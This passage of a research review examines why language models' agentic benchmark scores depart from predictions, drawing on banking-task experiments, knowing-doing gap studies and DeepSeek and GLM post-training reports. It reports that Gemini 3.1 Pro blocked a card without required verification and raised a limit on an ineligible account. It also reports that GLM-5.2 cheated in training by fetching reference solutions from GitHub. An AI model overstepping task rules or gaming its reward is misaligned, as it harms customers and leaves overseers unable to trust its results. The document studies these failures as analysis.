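Fable 5 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the seven foundational tests, yet its predicted operation score was 6 points lower. Self-monitoring may be the reason, because these two models have the highest scores on it. When the Claude models are left out of the fit, the only remaining model with a high self-monitoring score is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did badly. When the Gemini models are left out, the highest scorers are Claude models, which did well. Each family may therefore be making the other's gap between observed and predicted scores look larger. The 16-point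 difference between the two models' observed operation scores is more reliable than the 22-point difference between their gaps.

Guo and colleagues also used the operation scores to predict each model's task results. The average error was 6.9 points with foundational scores alone and 4.6 with operation scores added. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the operation scores and task results come from the same trajectories. A model that takes a wrong action gets a lower action score and usually fails the task as well.

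The annotator is another source of uncertainty. The pipeline accepted 1,439 of the 1,451 trajectories automatically and an AI assistant settled the other 12, without an independent check by two human annotators. The annotator didn't see the task result, but its instructions allowed for "outcome anchors", which may have revealed something about how an attempt ended.

### The same differences on other tasks and from the same starting point

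The gaps persist when the tasks change. Guo and colleagues divided 93 tasks into two sets with no shared scenarios and recalculated every gap in each set. The two rankings of models correlated at 0.80. Across 20 other divisions, the median correlation was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.55. For progress monitoring alone, the median was also 0.76, but for recovery it was only 0.20. Both sets use the same foundational scores, so a mistaken prediction would recur in both. The high correlations therefore show that models behave consistently across banking tasks, not that the predictions are right.

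In another experiment, Guo and colleagues restarted Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 from identical points in the middle of a task, with the same conversation so far, bank database and available tools. At one checkpoint, a customer had reported a stolen card. Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three repetitions, and did so again in all three when an added instruction told it to identify the applicable requirements and any missing evidence before acting. GLM and Fable never made this mistake, although neither finished protecting the card in the single step allowed. At another checkpoint, Gemini correctly raised the cash-machine limit on one account and then also raised it on an ineligible account.

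Gemini repeatedly broke a rule at four of the 18 checkpoints, GLM at two and Fable at one. That is the expected order, but a difference between four and one could be chance, and the researchers had looked at some of these cases before choosing them. They tried the added instruction at only four checkpoints. The experiment does rule out that the models differed only because Gemini got into worse situations earlier in the task.

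Correcting a single step rarely rescued an attempt. Guo and colleagues edited individual plans or tool calls in trajectories from three models, then let the models continue. In 12 of the 17 groups of cases, the edits made no difference to the average task score. Correcting one tool name turned a failure into a success, but the same correction didn't work in another repetition of the case.

### Recognizing a problem and acting on it

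A model can describe a situation correctly and still do the wrong thing, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures this gap in a simulated electronics importer. Each week for 26 weeks, a model reads figures on stock, demand and shipping, works out whether something has gone wrong, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Every order must include a written explanation, so the researchers could compare the model's account of the situation with what it ordered.

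Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5 all detected between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the result of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is the result of a statistical policy that uses the same figures as the model. Two of the four would have saved money by following the simple rule. Those two detected problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, which suggests they spent more on protection than it was worth.

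This is good evidence that the models' differences arose after the diagnosis. It doesn't show that they failed to act on the diagnosis, since a model can diagnose the problem correctly without being able to work out how much to order. The statistical policy simulates about 200 possible futures before each order, using the exact probabilities behind the simulation, whereas the models received only a description in words.

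Tool calls give a simpler test, because a model that recognizes it needs a tool should call it. In one setting of *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), every task required an external tool. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly that it needed the tool but didn't call it. This was 43 percentage points more common than the opposite mismatch, calling the tool after judging it unnecessary. The difference was only 2 points in the reasoning version of the same model, so different post-training may be enough to nearly close the gap.

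*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared when four small open models needed a tool with when they used one. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. The models then got a calculator or a search tool. Their decisions about whether to use it were wrong for 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calculator calls, while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly failures to call the calculator when it was needed.

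The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed a tool. In most of the models' wrong decisions that they traced, the classifier was right. When they used the classifier to decide whether to call a tool, Qwen3-8B's error rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 42% to 9%. The model evidently contained the information needed to decide correctly, but that doesn't prove it could have used it. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

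Stronger models still leave out necessary tool calls. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), missing calls caused 55% to 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures and 52% to 55% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 36% to 40% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, which more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. Changing the agent framework moved a model's score by only 2 or 3 points. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro fail in nearly the same way, so missing calls are unlikely to explain why Gemini models fall further below their predictions than OpenAI's.

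### Working habits

Models can also get similar results by working in different ways. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 26% of banking tasks when searching from the command line, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 25%, but GPT-5.2 ran 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes other habits, based on an audit of about 6,000 trajectories from hard tasks. GPT-5.4 tends either to solve a task quickly or to give up. Claude models take a similar number of turns on easy and hard tasks. Gemini relies heavily on web searches and sometimes drops a correct first idea after finding conflicting information online. That could hurt it on agentic tasks in particular, since it can't search during a question-answering test without tools. However, the clearest examples came from knowledge questions. Models from all three developers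 failed most often because of wrong facts, programming errors, and code that passed the visible tests but not the hidden ones.

Even strong agents are weak at checking finished work. *CLI-Universe* (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the main cause of each failed attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The most common cause was checks that were too weak for Claude Opus (36% of failures) and missing or incorrect checks for GPT (47%). A 32-billion-parameter model failed more often in carrying out the work, and repeating the same step was the main cause of 23% of its failures.

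*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) makes the broadest comparison. The researchers selected 27,803 of 345,667 published trajectories, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. An AI annotator labeled what the model was doing at each step, and software measured the model's word choice. After adjusting for the task and the harness, the researchers kept 79 features that were stable for each model and differed between models, and reduced them to six traits. The two action traits are how often a model states a plan and how much it analyzes what it has just seen. The other four concern its language.

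Only planning correlated with success (0.38). Newer models also plan more, so the correlation may partly reflect general progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 plan the most, and almost all OpenAI models plan less than average. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, so some of their planning may be missing from the trajectories.

Across the nine models in the banking study that also have planning scores, the correlation between planning and the capability realization gap is about 0.77, but this is largely due to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which plans less than average and has by far the largest shortfall. Without that model, the correlation is 0.43, which is too weak with eight models to be good evidence that planning explains the gap. MiniMax M3 plans a good deal and still fell short of its predicted performance in the banking study.

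Planning also doesn't explain the largest departures in METR's time horizons. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell furthest below its prediction and Claude Opus 4.5 rose furthest above its own, but both have almost exactly average planning scores. The planning scores are also uncertain. When a human labeled 56 of the steps the AI annotator had labeled, the human found planning in 11 and the AI found it in 22. They agreed on which steps involved planning only slightly more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

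## Does agentic post-training cause the departures?

Post-training for agentic work can produce departures in open-weight models as large as those in Claude and Gemini models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has more than once retrained a model and raised its agentic scores by about 20 points while its science scores hardly moved. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Claude or Gemini because Anthropic and Google don't publish how they train them. Agentic post-training is a likely cause of their departures, but nobody has shown this.

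### How developers train a model for agentic work

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, describes the method in unusual detail. The method starts with tasks whose results software can check. For coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports paired with fixes from GitHub, where programmers share code, and filtered them. An AI agent then installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

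For search tasks, which needed a different check, one agent explored an obscure topic on the web and wrote a question and a reference answer. Several other agents tried to answer the question, and a checking agent kept it only if the reference answer was right and all the other agents' answers were wrong.

For its general tasks, DeepSeek had an agent create everything, including the database, the tools and the program that checks the solution. In one example, the model has to plan a three-day trip that never repeats a hotel or restaurant and keeps to a budget that depends on the hotel's price. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. The whole collection contained 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 problems to solve by running code, and 4,417 general tasks.

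Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it prompted the model to call tools while it reasoned. The model did this unreliably, but it produced enough good trajectories to start reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek then trained a separate specialist model for each of six fields, three of them agentic: coding, search and general tool use. The final model learned to imitate examples generated by the specialists. It performed only slightly worse than they did, and a further round of reinforcement learning removed the difference.

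In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely and every step of the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change. It therefore discourages even a sensible first command if the attempt later fails.

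If all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the tasks have to be hard but not impossible. DeepSeek kept a general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek's previous model succeeded 12% of the time, while GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time.

Longer tasks also complicate training. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, attempts ran so long that Z.ai had to split them into pieces, which it couldn't easily average. It therefore switched to PPO, an algorithm in which a second model evaluates each attempt individually. GLM-5.2 also cheated more often than GLM-5.1 during training, for instance by fetching reference solutions from GitHub. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and used a language model to identify which were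 shortcuts. For those calls, GLM-5.2 received dummy data instead of the real result.

Agentic post-training takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training, though that figure also includes training for reasoning and general helpfulness, so agentic training accounts for only part of it.

### Agentic and science scores before and after

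Comparing successive releases of the same model is close to an experiment, because much of the model stays the same. The table shows the change in percentage points from the earlier release to the later one in each pair.

| Earlier and later model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | GPQA Diamond | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 to V3.1 (reasoning off) | +20.6 | +18.0 | +6.5 | More training on long documents |
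| DeepSeek R1-0528 to V3.1 | +21.4 | +25.6 | −0.9 | More training on long documents |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.1-Terminus | +2.4 | +5.4 | +0.6 | Fewer language mix-ups, new search tools |
| DeepSeek V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.8 | New attention mechanism, more training on long documents |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp to V3.2 | +5.3 | – | +2.5 | More reinforcement learning of all kinds |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Flash 0731 | – | +17 | +1 | Not disclosed |
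| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | – | +17.5 | +5.0 | Longer context, new reinforcement learning algorithm |

DeepSeek reported the scores for V3, R1, V3.1 and the V3.1-Terminus update. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* republishes DeepSeek's scores for that model, and NVIDIA lists Z.ai's own scores for the GLM models. Only the V4 Flash scores, from Artificial Analysis (2026), are independent. Terminal-Bench has changed over time, so gains on it can be compared within a row but not between the older and newer models.

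V3, R1 and V3.1 are the most informative group because all three derive from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. R1-0528 beat V3-0324 by 13 points on GPQA Diamond and by 36 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, but scored 1 point lower on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points lower on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek then optimized V3.1's post-training for tools and agents. V3.1 matched R1-0528's score on GPQA Diamond and beat it by 21 points on SWE-bench Verified and 26 on Terminal-Bench. The agentic scores therefore rose with the tool and agent training, whereas the reasoning training had raised only the general scores.

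DeepSeek ran V3.1 on these two agentic tests with extended reasoning off, but the science score in the R1 comparison is from the mode with reasoning on. This makes little difference to the argument because both modes use the same trained parameters.

The effect is large enough to account for Claude's reputation. If SWE-bench Verified has a slope between 0.08 and 0.21, the two example values used earlier, the rise from 44.6% to 66.0% corresponds to 4 to 11 ECI points, compared with Claude's advantage of about 3 points in software engineering.

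V3.2's gains are harder to attribute. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, rose by 12 points, but it also gained 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 4 on AIME 2025. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agentic and alignment training in a single stage. V3.2-Exp had also received reinforcement learning in search and coding environments, so not all of the 85,000 agentic tasks can be counted as additional training behind V3.2's gains.

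V3.2 also keeps its reasoning between tool calls, until the user sends a new message. DeepSeek found that discarding it, as R1's method would, makes the model think through the whole problem again after each call. Keeping the reasoning can't explain much of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, though, since V3.2 scored 72.1% with reasoning switched off and 73.1% with it on. It may matter more on other benchmarks, since switching reasoning on raised the score on MCP-Mark, a test of tool use, from 26.5% to 38.0%.

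### An independent test of DeepSeek V4 Flash

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the case with the best evidence from outside the developer's own tests. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that the July version has the same structure and size as the April preview, but that DeepSeek retrained it in an upgrade focused on agents. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the change as a new round of fine-tuning and notes that DeepSeek has not explained how this round differed from the previous one.

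Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 17 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, to 79%, and 8 points on simulated banking tasks, to 31%. On GDPval-AA, its test of agentic office work, the model's rating rose from 1189 to 1559. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 370 points higher would be expected to win about 89% of direct comparisons. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose by only 1 point, and it still answered 37% of factual questions correctly.

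The new version used 12% fewer output tokens than the old one across the whole index, so it did not get these results by writing more. Like the preview, it accepts only text, so a change in vision training can't be responsible either.

The retraining also improved some reasoning scores. The score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, rose from 8% to 17%. This multiplied the odds of success by 2.4, slightly more than on Terminal-Bench. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 5 points. Either DeepSeek also trained the model on hard reasoning problems, or the agentic training helped with them. V4 Flash's agentic scores clearly rose relative to its scores for scientific and factual knowledge, but it is less clear that they rose relative to its scores for difficult reasoning.

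GLM-5.2 improved even more broadly. Its odds of success rose by a factor of 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.2 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 1.7 on GPQA Diamond. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* gives a fuller comparison, in which the model's score rose from 4.6% to 20.9% on CritPt and from 18% to 46.2% on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Whether GLM-5.2 improved more as an agent than it did in general therefore depends on which two tests one compares.

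Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, better isolates the effect of post-training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that post-training produced every gain. Z.ai's reported scores, which SemiAnalysis collected, rose from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, from 46.2% to 66.9% on DeepSWE, and from 19.4% to 42.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long coding tasks. These gains show that post-training alone can substantially raise agentic scores, but without corresponding science scores, they don't show that GLM-5.3 improved more at agentic work than at everything else.

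### Post-training compared with model size

DeepSeek also updated V4 Pro, the larger model in the same family, in August 2026. V4 Pro has 1.65 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time, while V4 Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. There are now four models, two sizes with two rounds of post-training each, so one can compare the effect of size with the effect of post-training. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives DeepSeek's scores for all four on nine agentic benchmarks and on Humanity's Last Exam.

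| Model | Average of nine agentic benchmarks | DeepSWE | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, preview | 31.8 | 7.3 | 34.8 |
| V4 Pro, preview | 37.1 | 12.8 | 37.7 |
| V4 Flash 0731 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 37.8 |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 42.7 |

The update added about 26 points to each model's agentic average, while going from Flash to Pro added only 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, each change added 3 to 5 points. Greater model size therefore raised agentic and exam scores by similar amounts, while the new post-training raised agentic scores far more than exam scores.

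The updated Flash and the Pro preview score within 0.1 points of each other on Humanity's Last Exam, but the updated Flash scores 20 points higher on agentic work, despite being the smaller model. Predicting agentic performance from this exam would therefore greatly underestimate the updated Flash or greatly overestimate the Pro preview.

DeepSeek ran these tests itself and chose the nine benchmarks, two of which are internal. According to the copy of the model's description in Crusoe AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, the new version ran in DeepSeek's own harness on the public coding benchmarks. If the preview ran in a different harness, some of the gain comes from that change. The effect is probably small for Flash, since DeepSeek reports a gain of 21 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Artificial Analysis found 17.

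The results for Pro are much less certain. DeepSeek reports 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) reports 54.7% over three full runs. That 33-point difference is twice the gain DeepSeek reports for the update. Vals AI did find the new model better overall, with its general index rising from 42.9% to 52.4%. One of the largest gains, from 10% to 49%, was on ProofBench, which Vals AI counts as a reasoning test.

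Agentic post-training may cause the gap by teaching a model the conventions of particular harnesses. V3.2 had a mismatch of this kind with Terminus, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench. Terminus passes tool results to the model as user messages, and V3.2 discards its reasoning whenever a user message arrives, so it loses that reasoning after every command. DeepSeek instead ran V3.2 with reasoning in Claude Code, where it scored 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With reasoning switched off, V3.2 scored 39.3% in Terminus. V4 keeps its reasoning across user messages, so this fault doesn't explain its low score at Vals AI, but other mismatches could.

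### Changing only the training

Two released models nearly always differ in several ways, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of agentic post-training. DeepSeek ran a more controlled experiment for V3.2. It started from the model after supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning only on the synthetic general tasks, with extended reasoning switched off. The model improved substantially on tau2-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, and neither long reasoning nor other reinforcement learning data could account for the gains.

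This experiment is the most direct evidence that agentic training causes better agentic scores. DeepSeek didn't measure science or mathematics scores, so the experiment doesn't prove that agentic performance rose relative to general ability. But practice at planning trips and querying databases seems unlikely to have much improved the model's knowledge of subjects like graduate-level chemistry.

The kind of agentic task used in training also mattered. V3.2-Exp had received reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments, and DeepSeek found that this training did not improve its results on the same three tests. A developer that concentrates on coding agents could therefore produce a model with a large positive residual on SWE-bench and no residual on customer service tasks. This part of the comparison is less controlled, because V3.2-Exp is a separate model with its own history.

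A comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking suggests the same, although the two models come from different developers and different bases. In DeepSeek's tests, Kimi scored 2 points higher than V3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 1 point higher on AIME 2025. On Tool-Decathlon, which consists of long tasks across many applications, V3.2 scored 35.2% and Kimi 17.6%. The gap was only 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing.

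DeepSeek's method of training specialists is another reason to expect uneven models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction following, then merged them into one model. To do this, it had the model write its own answers and trained it to bring each one closer to what the relevant expert would have written. A developer using this method can strengthen the agentic expert without changing the mathematical one. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether it did this for the summer updates to V4.

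### A sibling trained only to reason

A developer can also change a model's residual without agentic training, by raising or lowering the general scores used in the prediction. DeepSeek released Speciale, a sibling of V3.2 whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data and penalized long answers less.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% | 30.6% |
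| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics contest) | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2386 | 2701 |

Speciale generates much more text to get its higher general scores, using about 16,000 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond compared with 7,000 for V3.2. DeepSeek reported no agentic scores for Speciale, but if it were as good an agent as V3.2, it would look like an underperformer because its general scores would predict better agentic performance. This happened with R1, whose long reasoning raised its science and mathematics scores far above V3's but did not improve its bug fixing.

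Training that neglects contest mathematics can make an ordinary agent look unusually good, because it lowers the general benchmark score used to predict agentic performance. Residuals alone can't distinguish this from better agentic training. Comparing models' agentic scores can help, because a model whose training merely neglected mathematics would not be ahead on the agentic tests.

### Longer context and earlier training

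An agentic trajectory can fill a very long context, so training on long documents might by itself have improved V3.1's agentic scores. DeepSeek expanded that training from roughly 126 billion tokens (word fragments) for the original V3 to 839 billion for V3.1.

The step from V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp helps test this. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp on a further 944 billion tokens of the same kind of long-document data while introducing an attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) that takes less compute. It kept the two models' training settings aligned to measure the new mechanism's effect. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond changed by 1 point or less. Some other scores rose or fell by 2 or 3 points. BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese web-search test, rose from 45.0% to 47.9%, and Humanity's Last Exam fell from 21.7% to 19.8%. More long-document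 training, without new post-training, evidently did little. It could still have helped V3.1, which started with much less of it, or the new attention mechanism could have cancelled out a benefit, but neither seems likely to account for 20 points.

Agent-like data added before post-training is a stronger alternative explanation, at least for differences between developers. Qin and colleagues describe a growing trend of adding it. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes a model that received agentic "mid-training", a stage between the main text training and post-training. The model uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time, yet Alibaba reports leading results on a range of research-agent benchmarks. *QUEST* (2026) combines mid-training, imitation and reinforcement learning in a published recipe that uses only synthetic tasks. Its 35-billion-parameter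 model approaches or beats closed research agents on eight benchmarks.

Neither result separates the effect of mid-training from that of later stages. But both make it harder to say what a model was like before agentic training, because its base may already have been trained on thousands of trajectories. That earlier training could explain part of the spread that Qin and colleagues found among finished models whose bases had similar MMLU scores. It can't explain GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, because both started from the same base.

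Knowledge seems to depend more on the earlier stages of training. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to using less compute in pre-training than the leading closed models, and plans to use more. V4 Flash's unchanged accuracy on factual questions fits this account. If post-training can add a lot of agentic skill but very little knowledge, agentic performance will depart from what knowledge tests predict whenever developers spend different amounts on post-training.

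Memorized answers may also have raised some scores, especially on SWE-bench Verified, because DeepSeek's coding tasks come from the same kind of public source as the benchmark's.

### Claude and Gemini

Evidence from open models shows that post-training can cause departures as large as those observed. Whether it did so in Claude and Gemini has to be inferred from their scores. DeepSeek's comparison of late-2025 models illustrates Claude's profile well.

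| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.4% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 82.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.7% | 26.3% | 37.7% | 25.1% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1480 | 2537 | 2708 | 2386 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| Tool-Decathlon | 38.6% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 35.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 scored far below the other models in programming contests and on Humanity's Last Exam, but it had the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified and Tool-Decathlon. Neglecting contest problems would explain the low scores but not the high ones. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic put relatively more of its post-training into agentic work and less into contests. However, a base model trained on more agent-like data, or agentic training that was better rather than more extensive, would produce much the same scores.

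In Z.ai's comparison of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest GPQA Diamond score, at 94.3%, but scored only 10% on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58%. The preview of DeepSeek V4 Flash similarly scored about 90% on GPQA Diamond and 7% on DeepSWE. Retraining raised its DeepSWE score to 54% without making the model larger. A weakness like Gemini's therefore needn't come from the base model or its size, and Google could probably fix much of it in post-training.

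A score of 10% from such a capable model might also mean that it can't work properly in the harness. Gemini models had also done well at some kinds of agentic work before then. In DeepSeek's tests, Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, tau2-Bench and MCP-Universe. If Google's post-training is the cause, the problem is more likely a narrow range of training tasks or harnesses than a lack of agentic training, since a model with hardly any agentic training would not have led on those three tests.

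## Does agentic training improve other abilities?

Training a model on some agentic tasks usually improves its performance on others, but typically by only a few percentage points, while scores on the trained tasks can rise by 50 points or more. Reasoning scores often rise as well. Knowledge scores tend to stay level or fall, especially when the model learns by imitation.

### Three predictions

An agentic residual grows when training raises agentic performance by more than it raises general performance. What a large residual means depends on which other tasks improve along with the trained ones:

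1. Training improves only tasks that resemble the training tasks. A high residual on SWE-bench would then reflect practice at fixing bugs, and the same model might be an ordinary agent in a simulated bank.
2. Training also improves agentic tasks with unfamiliar tools and subjects, but not knowledge tests. That would suggest a shared agentic skill, and the model should beat its predictions on most agentic tests.
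3. Training improves everything. General scores would then rise along with agentic ones, so the predicted score would catch up and the residual would fade.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) offers a useful measure for comparing experiments. It divides a model's gain on other tasks by its gain on mathematics, the subject it was trained in. The same ratio works for agentic training:

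transfer = 100 × average gain on other tasks / gain on the trained kind of task

A value near 0 means narrow practice, 100 means the other tasks gained just as much, and a negative value means they got worse.

### Training in one simulated world and testing in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The model shops for a product in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts items in a game in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost.

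| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others, a transfer of 8%. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, a transfer of 7%. These results are close to the first prediction, although scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 28 of the 40 comparisons across both models.

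The biggest gain outside the training environment came on WebShop after training on SearchQA. Both depend on searching. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The biggest loss was also on WebShop, after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to rely on that list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15% to 28%.

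Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a more discouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained the model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). As its scores rose in the training environment, they fell in the others. Training the model beforehand to imitate successful trajectories protected its performance in the environments those trajectories came from, but performance dropped significantly in any environment they didn't cover.

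The two studies used different models and partly different environments, so it isn't clear why their results disagree about the direction of the effect. In both, the models were small and initially weak, so they had a lot to learn about each environment's rules, whereas frontier models already know things like how to use a shop's search box.

### From office work to software engineering

A larger, newer model carried over more of its training to other abilities. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from Kimi K2.6 and then received reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

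| Test | Before | After | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| tau2-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (tool calling) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

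The model's scores on the five outside tests rose by 5.4 points on average, a transfer of 31%. This ratio is much higher than in the simulated worlds, mainly because the model gained less on the office tasks themselves. The gains on outside tests were similar in percentage points.

SWE-bench Pro is the most informative of the five benchmarks because it is far removed from office work and has 731 tasks. The 5.8-point gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of tasks. If the benchmark's slope is between 0.08 and 0.21, as in the earlier examples, the gain corresponds to 1.5 to 4 ECI points. Claude's usual advantage in software engineering, about 3 ECI points, falls within that range. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to only two or three tasks.

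In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the same model's behavior on SWE-bench Pro before and after training. The trained model ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less, and its fixes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, both versions had to move some functions out of a larger component. The original model only checked that the new functions existed, while the trained one also searched for code that still called the old ones. This kind of checking is useful in almost any agentic task.

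The model may have learned these habits by imitating Kimi K2.6, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the office tasks. Ritchie and colleagues also didn't compare office training with the same amount of software training, and they did only one training run. Further passes through the same 363 tasks made the model worse.

The same group had earlier trained another model on simulated customer support, and *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that it gained 7.4% on the retail part of tau2-Bench and 4.5% on BFCL questions that need several tool calls at once. The model also improved on Tool-Decathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. These researchers all work at Surge AI, which produces such training tasks and so has an interest in showing that they are widely useful.

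### From coding and synthetic tools to other agentic work

Transfer within a field can be much larger. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, already a coding specialist, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks can take hours and are much longer than any in the training set, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Two of the three harnesses used in the evaluations were not used in training.

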